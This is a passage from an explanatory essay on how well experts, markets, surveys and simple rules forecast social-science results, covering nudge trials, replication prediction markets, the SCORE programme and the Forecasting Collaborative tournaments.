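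Even so, the average forecast would have been less accurate than a forecast of zero in all three studies. Its squared error would have been at least 5.4 for the gym, 5.8 for the flu messages and 11.4 for the nudge-unit trials, compared with 0.03, 4.8 and 7.5 for zero. The flu comparison is close, and Bowen's estimate of how much people overestimated the effects there is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 5.90), so the average forecast from a different group might have been more accurate than zero.

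The nudges still had some effect. The text messages raised vaccinations by about 2 per 100 people, which could be well worth the price of a text. Zero was a better forecast than most experts gave, but it was still wrong, and anyone who relied on it would have cancelled a useful programme.

Bowen also compared the economists' predictions in the effort experiment with a more demanding rule. He drew straight lines between the three scores the economists had seen and read off a prediction for each of the other treatments from the expected payment alone. This leaves out effects that behavioural economists study, such as impatience and sensitivity to wording. In one version, he assumed that workers didn't care about money for the Red Cross, and in another that they valued it as much as their own pay.

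The economists' mean squared error was 49,884. The version without concern for the Red Cross had an error of 49,865 and the version with it had an error of 34,639, neither significantly different from the economists' error. Bowen found that the economists had exaggerated the psychological effects. For example, they predicted that a two-week delay in payment would reduce effort by 71 points, but it reduced effort by 25.

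But this compares the rule with a single economist. An average error of 93 points suggests that the 208 experts together would have beaten both versions comfortably. The rule also had a good deal of knowledge built in, since it included the assumption that people work harder for more money and three actual results showing how much harder.

Comparisons like this are easier to interpret if researchers plan them when they collect the forecasts. For *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), forecasters predicted the results of 20 experiments in which players contribute to a common pot and can pay to punish each other. The forecasters saw how well each group had cooperated without punishment and predicted how well it would cooperate with punishment, so they could forecast no effect by repeating the figure they had been shown. They knew that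 the researchers would score them by squared error.

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, reports that language models beat a forecast of zero effect on recent trials, so experts' poor record against that forecast also doesn't show that nobody can do better.

### Why forecasters expect too much

Bowen suggests that forecasters concentrate on the treatment and forget everything else that affects behaviour. For example, one of the gym treatments told people that they were "gritty", but whether they went to the gym over the next four weeks also depended on their work, health, the weather and many other things that a forecaster reading about grit may not have considered.

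He also notes that the studies were probably harder to predict than most questions in the field, since researchers tend to run experiments when the answer isn't obvious. This could explain why forecasts scatter widely around the truth, but not why they are nearly always too high.

Experience may help a little. In the nudge-unit study, people who had run more than five such trials overestimated the effects by 2.20 percentage points, which was 1.44 points less than people who had run none. The difference was not statistically significant, and their overestimate was still larger than the average effect of the nudges.

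If forecasters are optimistic because they lack evidence about the treatment, a disappointing pilot study should lower their forecasts. An experiment with 280 academics and policy researchers in the United States and Pakistan tested this. The participants predicted the effects of a programme in the Pakistani province of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, where politicians recorded phone messages for their constituents and some of the messages asked a question that people could answer on the keypad. The programme had no effect on what people thought of the politician or the government, or on whether they intended to hold politicians to account. The average forecasts were often more than five times the measured effects.

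The researchers randomly varied what forecasters had to think about before predicting. Some learned that there had been a pilot. Some had to estimate how many households would pick up the phone and answer the question, which might have reminded them how easily such a programme can fail. Neither prompt significantly changed the predicted effects. The forecasters then learned that the pilot had found nothing and could revise their answers. Only those who did not claim expertise in the area lowered their forecasts as the researchers had expected.

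The experts knew that the team had gone ahead with a larger trial after the pilot failed, so they may have assumed that it had fixed the problem. This was also a single trial that found no effect, so any positive forecast would look too optimistic. Still, the self-described experts reacted less to direct evidence than other people did, which fits the finding from the 100 projects that expertise in a field doesn't improve accuracy.

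### Shrinkage and sample size

If forecasters are habitually too optimistic, a researcher can correct for it. Shrinkage means pulling a forecast towards zero or another benchmark. The simplest version multiplies every forecast by the same number, usually between 0 and 1. If a researcher has past forecasts with known results, the factor that gives the smallest squared error is:

factor = sum of (forecast × result) ÷ sum of (forecast × forecast)

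In the example of the three programmes, the forecasts were 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 SD and the results were 0.02, 0.08 and 0.14 SD. The factor is the sum of each forecast times its result (0.060) divided by the sum of the squared forecasts (0.140), or about 0.43.

| Programme | Forecast (SD) | Shrunk forecast (SD) | Result (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

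The original forecasts miss by 0.12 SD on average, compared with 0.08 SD for predicting zero and about 0.01 SD for the shrunk forecasts. Shrinkage doesn't change the order of the programmes, so it can correct the size of a forecast but can't help anyone who has picked the wrong programme.

The example makes the method look more accurate than it would be in practice, because the factor is calculated from the same results it is used to predict. A real team has to take the factor from earlier studies and assume that forecasters are equally optimistic about the next one. The nudge studies show that this assumption can be badly wrong. Dividing the average effect by the average forecast gives a factor of about 0.47 for the flu messages, 0.32 for the nudge-unit trials and 0.07 for the gym. A team that applied the flu factor to the gym forecasts would have cut its prediction from 2.5 extra visits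 a week to about 1.2, which is still seven times the actual effect. The correction would have reduced the error, but a prediction of zero would have been more accurate.

In the effort experiment, the experts underestimated how much the treatments would differ. Their average forecast rose by only 0.53 points for each extra point of actual effort. Moving the forecasts closer to their common average would probably have made them less accurate.

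DellaVigna and Vivalt apply shrinkage to forecasts and give more weight to people who have been accurate before, and they call the results optimal forecasts. The Social Science Prediction Platform recommends the same steps to researchers and says that averaging even a small number of forecasts helps. One of the main uses of such forecasts is choosing a sample size.

The power of a trial is the probability that it will find a statistically significant effect if the true effect has a given size. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. For a trial with two equal groups and the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

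people per group = 15.7 ÷ (effect in SD)²

The team needs about 390 people per group if it forecasts an effect of 0.20 SD, and about 1,570 if it shrinks that forecast to 0.10 SD. Halving the effect quadruples the required sample because the formula divides by the square of the effect.

Suppose the team trusts the original forecast and recruits 390 people per group, but the true effect is 0.10 SD. The trial then has about 29% power instead of 80%, so it will probably miss the effect. If it does find a significant effect, the estimate must be at least 0.14 SD, because a smaller one would not be significant in a trial of that size. The published estimate would then be at least 40% too large, and anyone who used it to predict the next trial's result would again be too optimistic.

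Shrinking a forecast too far also wastes money. If the true effect is 0.20 SD, the team that recruited 1,570 people per group has paid for four times as many people as it needed. But it will at least have a precise estimate, whereas a team whose trial is too small may spend its whole budget without learning whether the programme works.

### Choosing the better of two policies

The people in these studies were poor at estimating the size of an effect, and in the nudge studies they would have been more accurate if they had predicted no effect. But many decisions only require knowing which of two options works better, and a forecaster who overestimates both equally can still rank them correctly.

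Evans and colleagues tested this in their review, which covers more than 3,000 outcomes. They looked for pairs of policies that researchers had tested on the same outcome, and checked how often the forecasts favoured the one with the larger effect. They tried six ways of combining the forecasts for each policy:

- the mean
- the median
- the highest forecast
- the lowest forecast
- the share of forecasters who expected that policy to do better than the other
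- the mean divided by the standard deviation, which favours policies that forecasters agree about

Evans and colleagues reported in 2025 that some of the six methods did better than random guessing, which is right half the time. This result is modest, since it implies that the choice of method matters and that at least one method had no clear advantage over chance. Evans and colleagues describe the performance of forecasts in certain tasks as weak to moderate.

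Forecasters can know a lot and still have a low success rate. Suppose two policies have true effects of 0.10 and 0.12 SD, and each trial has a standard error of 0.03. The weaker policy will come out ahead by chance in about a third of such pairs, so even a forecaster who knew the true effects would be right only 68% of the time. Mistakes about these pairs also matter little, because choosing the weaker policy loses only 0.02 SD. A policymaker would learn more from the average effect lost by following the forecasts than from the share of correct choices.

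How well people can rank treatments therefore depends on how much the treatments' effects differ. Bowen's figures allow a rough estimate of this variation, because the variance between treatments is the average squared effect minus the square of the average effect. In the gym megastudy, the effects of the 53 treatments typically differed from their average by an estimated tenth of a visit a week or less, so even a very good forecaster could not have ranked them reliably. In the nudge-unit trials, the effects varied by about 2.2 percentage points around an average of 1.61, so picking the right nudge could have more than doubled the benefit.

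The effort experiment also had large differences between treatments, and the experts' average forecast correctly ranked all six treatments without payment to the worker. Averaging was important because an individual's forecast, whether from a professor or an MTurk worker, had a rank correlation of about 0.4 with the results, which is a weak basis for choosing a treatment. An organisation that asks one adviser which programme to fund gets a forecast of that quality.

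## Predicting which published findings will replicate

Researchers also forecast whether published findings will hold up in a replication. In a replication, another team tests the same hypothesis on new participants, using methods as close as possible to the original. Most large replication projects count a replication as successful if it finds an effect in the original direction that is statistically significant at the 5% level. Forecasters therefore only have to predict the probability of success, not the size of the effect.

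The criterion is convenient but crude, because a replication can narrowly miss significance or find a real effect much smaller than the original. A forecaster can therefore be right about a finding but wrong about whether its replication will pass. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers, and 55% of the claims passed this test. When they applied thirteen criteria, the success rate ranged from 29% to 75%. Devezer and Buzbas (2026), in *The Difference Between “Replicable” and “Not replicable” is not Itself Scientifically Replicable*, object to adding up yes-or-no verdicts, since replications are rarely exact and may differ from each other in ways that matter.

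### How a prediction market works

Forecasters either state a probability for each study in a survey or trade contracts in a prediction market. A contract might pay $1 if the replication succeeds and nothing if it fails. Buying at $0.55 makes sense only for someone who thinks success is more than 55% likely, so researchers read the price as the group's probability. In 1995, the economist Robin Hanson proposed markets on scientific questions.

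Suppose the price is $0.55, and a trader who has read the original paper thinks the replication has a 75% chance of success. She buys 20 contracts from an automated market maker, a program that raises the price when people buy and lowers it when they sell. The replication markets used a standard pricing rule:

odds after = odds before × e^(contracts bought ÷ b)

The odds are the price divided by one minus the price, and the organisers choose b to set how fast prices move. If b is 100, her purchase raises the odds from 1.22 to 1.49, and the price from $0.55 to $0.60. The price rises while she is buying, so the 20 contracts cost her $11.49. She gains $8.51 if the study replicates and loses $11.49 if it doesn't. By her own estimate, she expects to gain 0.75 × $20 − $11.49 = $3.51.

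She could expect further gains by buying until the price reached $0.75, but she may not have the money or want to risk it, so the final price need not equal the traders' average belief. Anyone who thinks the price is too high can bet that the replication will fail, which pushes the price back down.

### The record of markets and surveys

Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, ran markets on whether 44 studies from three leading psychology journals would replicate. They held two rounds, with 47 and 45 active traders, and gave each trader $100. By the time the paper was published, 41 of the replications were finished, and only 16 had succeeded. If a price above $0.50 counts as a prediction of success, the markets were right about 29 of the 41 (71%). The average answer in a survey before trading was right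 about 23 of 40 (58%). Giving more weight to people who rated themselves as experts reduced this to 20 of 40.

In *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* (2016), Camerer, Dreber and colleagues repeated 18 experiments from two top economics journals, and 11 replicated. The 97 traders who bet on the results in a prediction market were too optimistic. Their average price of $0.75 implied that about 75% of the experiments would replicate. Camerer's group then repeated 21 experiments for *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (2018). If a replication failed at first, the team enlarged the sample until it had a 90% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the original. Thirteen of the 21 replicated, and a prediction market and a survey each predicted 18 of the 21 results correctly.

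*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled these forecasts with those for Many Labs 2, a psychology project in which many laboratories repeated each study. The last column of the table gives the score of a forecaster who made the same prediction for every study in the row and happened to choose the more common outcome.

| Project | Findings | Replicated | Markets correct | Surveys correct | Same answer every time |
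|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology journals | 40 | 38% | 70% | 58% | 63% |
| Economics experiments | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Many Labs 2 | 24 | 46% | 75% | 67% | 54% |
| *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 62% | 86% | 86% | 62% |
| All four | 103 | 49% | 73% | 66% | 51% |

In economics, neither method did better than predicting that everything would replicate. Over all 103 findings, though, both did clearly better than giving the same answer for every finding. The markets were right about 80% of the findings in the two projects with the most powerful replications (Many Labs 2 and the *Nature* and *Science* studies), compared with 67% in the other two. Some of the forecasts that appeared wrong in the other two projects may have looked that way because the replications failed to detect real effects.

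Forecasters were right more often when they predicted that a finding would fail to replicate than when they predicted that it would succeed. Of the 31 findings that the markets predicted would fail, only three replicated, while about a third of those predicted to replicate did not. This is consistent with forecasters being too optimistic overall, since the average market price implied a replication rate of 63% and the actual rate was 49%.

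The correlation between forecasts and outcomes, with success coded as 1 and failure as 0, was 0.58 for market prices and 0.56 for survey averages. In their later review, Evans and colleagues report 0.54 for market prices and 0.47 for survey means. The most recent study, *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026), found weaker correlations of 0.43 for markets and 0.26 for surveys on classic studies in social psychology and decision making. With only 28 studies, these estimates are very uncertain, and the survey figure is compatible with no relationship.

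Markets seem to have a small advantage over surveys, but it may not justify two weeks of trading. Gordon and colleagues found that market prices were closer to the outcomes on average, partly because they were more extreme than survey averages, but the difference in the share of correct predictions was not statistically significant. The two methods also tend to agree. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, which tested using prices to choose the studies to replicate, market prices and survey averages for 41 studies correlated at 0.90.

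### The SCORE programme

The largest test of replication forecasts is part of SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. SCORE began in 2019 and published its main results in April 2026. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), the programme involved 865 researchers and drew on 3,900 papers from 62 journals, in fields including criminology, education and finance. Most of the earlier forecasts were about psychology and economics experiments.

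Two teams collected human forecasts for 3,000 of the papers. Replication Markets used paid surveys and prediction markets, while repliCATS had groups discuss the claims and then combined their members' estimates mathematically. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) compared the forecasts with 37 high-powered replications. Median accuracy was 73% for Replication Markets (range 68% to 76%) and 68% for repliCATS (range 59% to 78%). The success rates of 76% and 78% that the Center for Open Science cites are for each team's best-performing measure.

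Both teams also had a median AUC of 0.76. AUC is the probability that a finding that replicated received a higher forecast than one that did not, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

These results are close to the earlier record of 73% for markets and 66% for surveys. They suggest that people can forecast replications in a wider range of fields, but not that they have improved since 2015. With 37 replications, an accuracy of 73% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the gap between the two teams could easily be due to chance.

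SCORE's machine forecasts were much less successful. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes three AI systems designed to predict the experts' judgements, including a prediction market with bots as traders. The systems matched the distribution of human judgements modestly well but could not tell claims that replicated from those that failed.

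The Center for Open Science then held a public competition for automated forecasts. It gave teams past replication results to learn from and, where available, each new claim's effect size and p-value (Center for Open Science, *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, 2025). It scored forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the study replicates and 0.64 if it fails. Someone who knows nothing can score 0.25 by always answering 0.5. The table shows each team's best model from the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*.

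| Round | Claims scored | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replicated among the fifth rated lowest | Replicated among the fifth rated highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 points below the highest fifth | – |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 33% | 78% |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 29% | 61% |

*Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a preprint on the first two rounds, reports that the median AUC rose from 0.53 in the first round to 0.66 in the second, after teams had received the first round's outcomes. That is still below the 0.76 of SCORE's human forecasters, though they forecast different claims and the best models did better than the median. The third round used health-behaviour studies, which replicated less often than the earlier claims, and the models gave too high a probability to the claims they rated most likely to replicate. In its *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results*, the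 Center for Open Science wrote that automated forecasts would need to score consistently below 0.20 to be a viable way to evaluate research.

### What the p-value alone can predict

Human forecasters can read the whole paper, but the p-value alone may give them much of the information they need. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as far from zero as the one observed if the true effect were zero. Gordon and colleagues divided the 103 findings at a p-value of 0.005. About 74% of those at or below it replicated, compared with 28% of those above it.

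This suggests a simple baseline, which is to predict that a finding will replicate if its p-value is 0.005 or less and that it will fail otherwise. The two rates imply that 34 of the 46 findings at or below that threshold replicated, as did 16 of the 57 above it. The rule would therefore have correctly predicted 75 of the 103 outcomes, the same number as the markets. Its predictions were less correlated with the outcomes than market prices were (0.46 compared with 0.58), but this comparison favours the markets because a price can express degrees of confidence, while the rule only sorts findings into two groups.

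In the economics project, Camerer and colleagues found that the original p-values and sample sizes were more closely related to the replication outcomes than peer beliefs were. Only one of the eight studies with a p-value below 0.01 failed to replicate.

*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* allows a more direct comparison, because its market opened at prices calculated from the p-values. These prices classified 76% of the replicated claims correctly, compared with about 69% for the final prices after trading and about 72% for the survey averages. The differences are too small to show that trading made the forecasts worse, but there is no sign that it improved them.

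A p-value is more informative when considered together with how plausible the hypothesis was. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 90 are true, and each study has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect. At the usual 5% threshold, they will get about 72 true positives and 46 false ones, so only 61% of their significant findings are true. If they count only p-values below 0.005, they keep about 45 true positives and 5 false ones, and the share rises to about 90%. If 500 of the hypotheses were true instead of 90, 94% of the significant findings would be true even at the usual threshold. Surprising findings with p-values just below 0.05 are therefore especially doubtful.

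Dreber and colleagues estimated that the hypotheses in their psychology studies had a median prior probability of only 9%. They derived this figure from the market prices, so it reflects the traders' bets and is not independent evidence that the traders judged plausibility well.

A study of people without training in the field gives better evidence about what forecasters use. Social Science Space's *What Does It Mean if the Public Is Decent at Predicting Replication* (2020) is an interview with Suzanne Hoogeveen and Alexandra Sarafoglou, who asked such people about 27 studies with known replication results. Participants were right 59% of the time with only a short description of the study, and 67% when also told how strong the original statistical evidence was. Common sense about what is plausible seems to help a little, and information about the evidence helps further.

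### Judging evidence and predicting new effects

Forecasters could achieve this record without a good theory of human behaviour, because the original study already gives them the direction of the effect and an estimate of its size. They only have to decide whether to believe it. A statistician who knew no psychology could have matched the markets by applying the p-value rule. Someone forecasting a new experiment has no such estimate and can be badly wrong, as were the practitioners who expected far too much from the gym nudges.

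The contrast also appears when the forecasting method stays the same. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* applied markets and surveys to a DARPA programme in which researchers tested hypotheses with new experimental designs. Neither predicted well which hypotheses the experiments would support. This was one programme with few hypotheses, so it may have been unusually hard to predict. But success at forecasting replications doesn't guarantee success with new experiments.

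Traders may still know something that the p-value leaves out, since their forecasts correlate more strongly with the outcomes than the p-value does. Before attributing that knowledge to a theory, researchers would need to show that forecasters who use the theory predict better than a good statistical rule, and that their advantage comes from the theory rather than from a general sense of which results look too good to be true.

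## The Forecasting Collaborative: social scientists against simple statistical models

Both a person and a simple formula can forecast a social trend from years of past data. In 2020, the psychologist Igor Grossmann of the University of Waterloo and his colleagues set up the Forecasting Collaborative to find out whether social scientists could predict better than such formulas. They ran two forecasting tournaments on how American society would change during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reported that social scientists were on average no more accurate than simple statistical models or members of the public, though this summary fits the first tournament better than the second.

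### The series and the teams

The organisers chose 12 monthly measures for the United States:

- Three measures of well-being, which the organisers estimated from the language of Twitter posts: life satisfaction, positive emotion and negative emotion.
- Three political measures from opinion polls: support for the Democrats, support for the Republicans, and polarization, which is the gap between the two parties' supporters in their approval of the president.
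- Six measures of attitudes from Project Implicit, a website where volunteers take tests: bias against African Americans, bias against Asian Americans, and the stereotype that men belong with careers and women with families. For each attitude, one measure is explicit (what people say in a questionnaire) and the other is implicit (how quickly they pair concepts in a computer task).

For the first tournament, each team received data from January 2017 to March 2020 and predicted every month from May 2020 to April 2021. Teams could choose which measures to forecast and how. The 86 teams, which had an average of 1.6 members, submitted 359 forecasts, each made up of one team's monthly predictions for one measure. In June 2020, the organisers also paid 802 members of the American public to make forecasts from the same data.

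In November 2020, the organisers showed the teams how they had done so far, supplied data up to September and invited newcomers. Another 34 teams joined, bringing the total to 120 for the second tournament. Their 546 forecasts were scored over the six months to April 2021.

About a third of those 546 forecasts had apparently not been updated since the spring. Teams from the first tournament updated only 180 of their forecasts, and the organisers' count of forecasting methods for the second tournament covers 367 forecasts. That leaves 179, the same number that teams had left unchanged. If these are the same forecasts, the second tournament's average understates how well people predicted when they used the newer data.

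### Scaling errors with MASE

An error of 2 percentage points in a poll can't be compared directly with an error of 0.02 on a bias test. The organisers therefore used the mean absolute scaled error (MASE):

MASE = average absolute error of the forecast ÷ average absolute month-to-month change in the past data

Suppose support for a party has typically changed by 0.5 points from one month to the next, and a team's forecasts miss by 1.5 points on average. The team's MASE is 1.5 ÷ 0.5 = 3 (lower is better). Its errors are three times as large as those from predicting each past month by repeating the month before.

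Grossmann and colleagues report in their supplement that the winning forecast of Republican support in the first tournament missed by an average of 1.57 percentage points and had a MASE of 1.61. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an average past monthly change of about 1 point. The average MASE for this measure was 5.3, so a typical team missed by about 5 points, a large error in an election year.

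A MASE above 1 doesn't necessarily mean a bad forecast, because the formula compares errors on tasks of different difficulty. It divides the average error of predictions up to a year ahead during the pandemic by the average error of predictions one month ahead before it. If a series that used to go up and down by 0.5 points a month starts rising by 0.5 points every month, a forecaster who repeats the last known value for all twelve months will miss by 0.5 points in the first month and 6 points in the twelfth. Her average miss is 3.25 points and her MASE is 6.5, although the series is moving no faster than before.

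MASE can also make a small error look large if the series had been very stable. The winning forecast of implicit bias against African Americans missed by only about 0.03, on a score that had averaged 0.32, but its MASE was 4.55.

For these reasons, the organisers also compared the scores with those from other contests. In the M4 competition, in which forecasters predicted 100,000 time series on subjects such as industry, tourism and population, the median MASE was 1.76. The social scientists did worse than that on seven of the 12 measures in the first tournament and five in the second.

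### The three baselines

The comparison with naive baselines is more informative, since the baselines had to cope with the same pandemic. The organisers used three, each of which relies on a different feature of the past:

- The historical mean assumes that the series will stay around its past average.
- The random walk starts from the latest value and adds changes like those seen in the past.
- Linear regression fits a straight line to past data and extends it.

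The organisers simulated each rule 10,000 times with randomly chosen pieces of the past data and averaged the resulting scores, instead of calculating a single forecast from each rule. For the historical mean, for example, they drew 12 past values at random and used them as the predictions for the next 12 months. This shows how much scores vary by chance, but it can make a baseline less accurate, because randomly drawn values tend to miss by more than their average does.

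Grossmann and colleagues checked how much this mattered. For most measures, the historical average and the random draws scored almost the same. For life satisfaction, though, their figures imply a MASE of about 1.4 for repeating the historical average in all 12 forecasts and 2.7 for the random draws. The social scientists' average score was 3.7, far worse than that of the historical average.

The main test required scientists to beat all three baselines significantly. Grossmann and colleagues compare this to safety checks on a nuclear reactor, where passing two out of three isn't good enough. The analogy is a little unfair to the scientists. In May 2020, nobody knew which baseline would do best on which measure, so a test against the best one chooses the baseline with hindsight. Comparing scientists with the average of the three avoids this problem but may be too lenient, because one very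 poor baseline can drag down the average, so it is worth looking at both comparisons.

### Results

The table lists the measures from easiest to hardest in the first tournament and shows where the scientists did significantly better than the public or than all three baselines.

| Measure | Average MASE, first tournament | Better than the public, first tournament | Better than all three baselines |
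|---|---|---|---|
| Gender–career stereotype, explicit | 1.04 | Yes | First tournament |
| Positive emotion | 1.22 | No | Neither |
| Gender–career stereotype, implicit | 1.37 | Yes | Second tournament |
| Polarization | 1.92 | Yes | Neither |
| Bias against Asian Americans, implicit | 2.19 | No | Second tournament |
| Support for Democrats | 3.05 | No | Neither |
| Bias against Asian Americans, explicit | 3.41 | No | Second tournament |
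| Life satisfaction | 3.69 | Yes | Neither |
| Negative emotion | 3.75 | No | Neither |
| Bias against African Americans, explicit | 4.68 | No | Second tournament |
| Support for Republicans | 5.30 | No | Neither |
| Bias against African Americans, implicit | 5.92 | No | Second tournament |

In the first tournament, scientists beat all three baselines on only one of the 12 measures, the explicit gender–career stereotype. Even there, the random draws made the scientists look better by comparison. The plain historical average would have had a MASE of about 1.2, fairly close to their 1.04.

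In the second tournament, the teams beat all three baselines on five measures, all about racial bias or gender stereotypes. They had overestimated bias against African Americans in the first tournament. The organisers suggest that George Floyd's death and the protests that followed changed racial attitudes, though they call this idea speculative. By November, forecasters could see any such change in the data, whereas a baseline that used all the months since January 2017 relied mostly on data from before it.

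Scientists did worst relative to a baseline on polarization in the second tournament, where linear regression made errors about half as large as theirs. The organisers divided each baseline's error by the scientists' error, so a ratio above 1 favours the scientists. For linear regression on polarization, the ratio was 0.51.

The scientists did better against the average of the three baselines, beating it on three measures in the first tournament and seven in the second. Over all measures in the second tournament, the baselines' errors were about 43% larger than the scientists' (ratio 1.43, 95% confidence interval 1.26 to 1.62). The Forecasting Collaborative calls this difference small, and the paper's summary leaves it out.

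The paper also says that linear regression beat even the five best forecasts for each measure about half the time. According to the supplement, however, regression beat at least one of those five on half of the measures in the first tournament and on three of the 12 in the second. This is a weaker result, because a rule that beats the fifth-best team may still lose to the other four. But the organisers picked the top five after seeing the results, so the comparison favoured teams that had been lucky.

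The comparison with the public is also less clear than the headline suggests. The estimated difference in accuracy favoured the scientists on 11 of the 12 measures and was significant on four. The overall difference was not significant in the organisers' main statistical model. It was significant in a simpler model that assumed the same advantage on every measure, but the scientists' training explained only about 1% of the variation in accuracy. These results fit a small general advantage as well as they fit no advantage.

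All these scores describe typical individual forecasts. For life satisfaction, individual teams had an average MASE of 3.69, but some forecasts were too high and others too low, and their average was close to what happened. Averaging did not make the forecasts of party support or negative emotion accurate, because most teams erred in the same direction.

MASE measures how far a forecast is from the actual level. Grossmann and colleagues also checked whether forecasts rose and fell in the same months as the actual series. Neither the scientists nor the public seemed able to predict these movements well. The average correlation was 0.05 for scientists in the first tournament and 0.07 in the second, compared with 0.06 for the public.

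### Why the second tournament went better

The second tournament's shorter span of six months does not explain its improved accuracy, because errors in the first tournament were larger in the first six months (MASE 3.16) than in the last six (2.59). Many measures moved sharply at the start of the pandemic and then began to return to their earlier levels. Forecasts that stayed close to the figures for early 2020 were therefore further off in the summer than in the following spring.

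Newer data mattered more. For teams that took part both times, the organisers compared the spring and autumn forecasts for the same period, November 2020 to April 2021. The average MASE was 2.54 for the spring forecasts and 1.99 for the autumn ones.

Seeing how their first forecasts turned out seems to have helped teams little. Teams that updated their forecasts with this feedback did no better than new teams, which had only the data. The reason teams gave for updating, whether the data, a theory or outside events, also made no detectable difference.

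### What went with accuracy

Teams described their methods in their own words, and two research assistants sorted the descriptions. In the first tournament, 51% of forecasts used data alone, 42% used only intuition or theory, and 7% combined data with theory or intuition. The split was similar in the second.

Forecasts that used past data were more accurate in both tournaments than those that did not, and the choice of approach explained 8% to 10% of the variation in accuracy. In the first tournament, they were also 0.39 standard deviations more accurate than the public's forecasts. Forecasts based only on intuition or theory were not significantly better than the public's, even though the scientists who made them had seen the same charts as everyone else.

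The benefit of data varied by measure. It was statistically significant for three measures in the first tournament and two in the second, and in those cases forecasts without data had about twice the error of forecasts with data. For positive and negative emotion, forecasts without data had somewhat smaller errors in both tournaments, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

The organisers then pooled all 905 forecasts to see which features of a team or method were associated with accuracy. Because they analysed the logarithm of MASE, their coefficients can be converted into approximate percentage differences in MASE.

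| Feature | Difference in error | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Team member had taken part in a forecasting tournament | 30% smaller | 1.0% |
| Team member had published on the topic | 23% smaller | 0.7% |
| Each step up a three-step scale of model complexity | 15% larger | 1.0% |

These percentages would matter to someone choosing a forecaster, but they are averages over widely scattered results. All the team and method features together explained about 4% of the variation, and the measure a team chose to forecast mattered far more.

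The result on complexity is hard to interpret because the research assistants were told to count forecasts from pure intuition as simple, so it doesn't only compare simple statistics with elaborate ones. The benefit of publications is more surprising, because knowledge of a topic did not help people predict experiments, either in DellaVigna and Pope's study of effort or on the Social Science Prediction Platform. Such knowledge may be more useful for predicting trends, because someone who has worked with a measure knows how much it usually moves, but the tournaments did not test this explanation.

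Neither a team's confidence in its forecast nor its self-rated expertise was associated with accuracy. Teams that considered the expected course of the pandemic were no more accurate than those that didn't. The paper's abstract reports that interdisciplinary teams were more accurate, but that difference was not statistically significant in the pooled analysis.

Winning the first tournament was weak evidence of skill, since only one of its first-placed teams was also among the winners of the second. Accuracy did carry over to some extent for 11 of the 12 measures, but this may be partly because some teams never changed their forecasts.

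### Whether the theories failed

The results can be read as a failed test of social-science theories, and the organisers' own account for a general audience, *The limits of expert judgment* in The Conversation, encourages that reading. It asks how confident anyone can be that theories explain complex real-world outcomes if researchers can't reproduce basic findings in controlled experiments.

But the tournaments scored teams, and more than half of the forecasts relied on past data. If a team fits a standard time-series model to polling figures, a bad forecast isn't evidence against any theory of political behaviour, and a good one isn't evidence for any. The winning forecast for explicit bias against African Americans in the first tournament came from a time-series regression with monthly adjustments, which contains no theory of prejudice.

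The other large group consisted mostly of participants who had relied on intuition. Only nine participants in the first tournament explicitly mentioned a theory, too few to analyse separately, so Grossmann and colleagues merged them into this group. The apparent comparison of theory with data is therefore mostly a comparison of intuition with data.

Nobody had worked out in advance what each theory implied for each measure, and theories can lead to opposite predictions. The instructions for the research assistants give two examples of forecasts based on theory. A team relying on hedonic adaptation, the idea that people return to their usual level of happiness after a major event, would have predicted that life satisfaction would recover. A team relying on the family stress model, under which social disruption and economic trouble cause large drops in life satisfaction, would have predicted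 a fall. Averaging the two teams' scores would not show how accurate either theory was.

A good score can also be misleading. The most accurate forecast of Republican support in the first tournament was based on the theory that people become more conservative when something threatens the social system. The team therefore expected the pandemic to help the Republicans. Republican support did turn out higher than most teams expected, but the teams also underestimated support for the Democrats, which a shift to the right would not explain. Before the pandemic, the polls had averaged 43% for the Democrats and 37% for the Republicans, so a fifth of respondents had chosen neither. Perhaps undecided voters picked a side as the 2020 election approached, in which case the winning team's forecast was right for the wrong reason.

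A forecast might also fail even though the theory behind it is right, because the team was wrong about the pandemic itself. Some teams had submitted predictions of COVID-19 cases or deaths, so Grossmann and colleagues checked whether the teams that predicted the pandemic well also predicted its social effects well. They found no significant relationship, but too few teams had made such predictions to rule one out.

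The results are still evidence against the idea that training in social science, as scientists ordinarily apply it, makes people good at forecasting national trends. The organisers chose these measures partly because published theories linked them to infectious disease or isolation. If social scientists had learned something useful from those theories, their unaided judgements should have been at least somewhat better than the public's, but the tournaments found no clear sign of that.

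### Objections and replies

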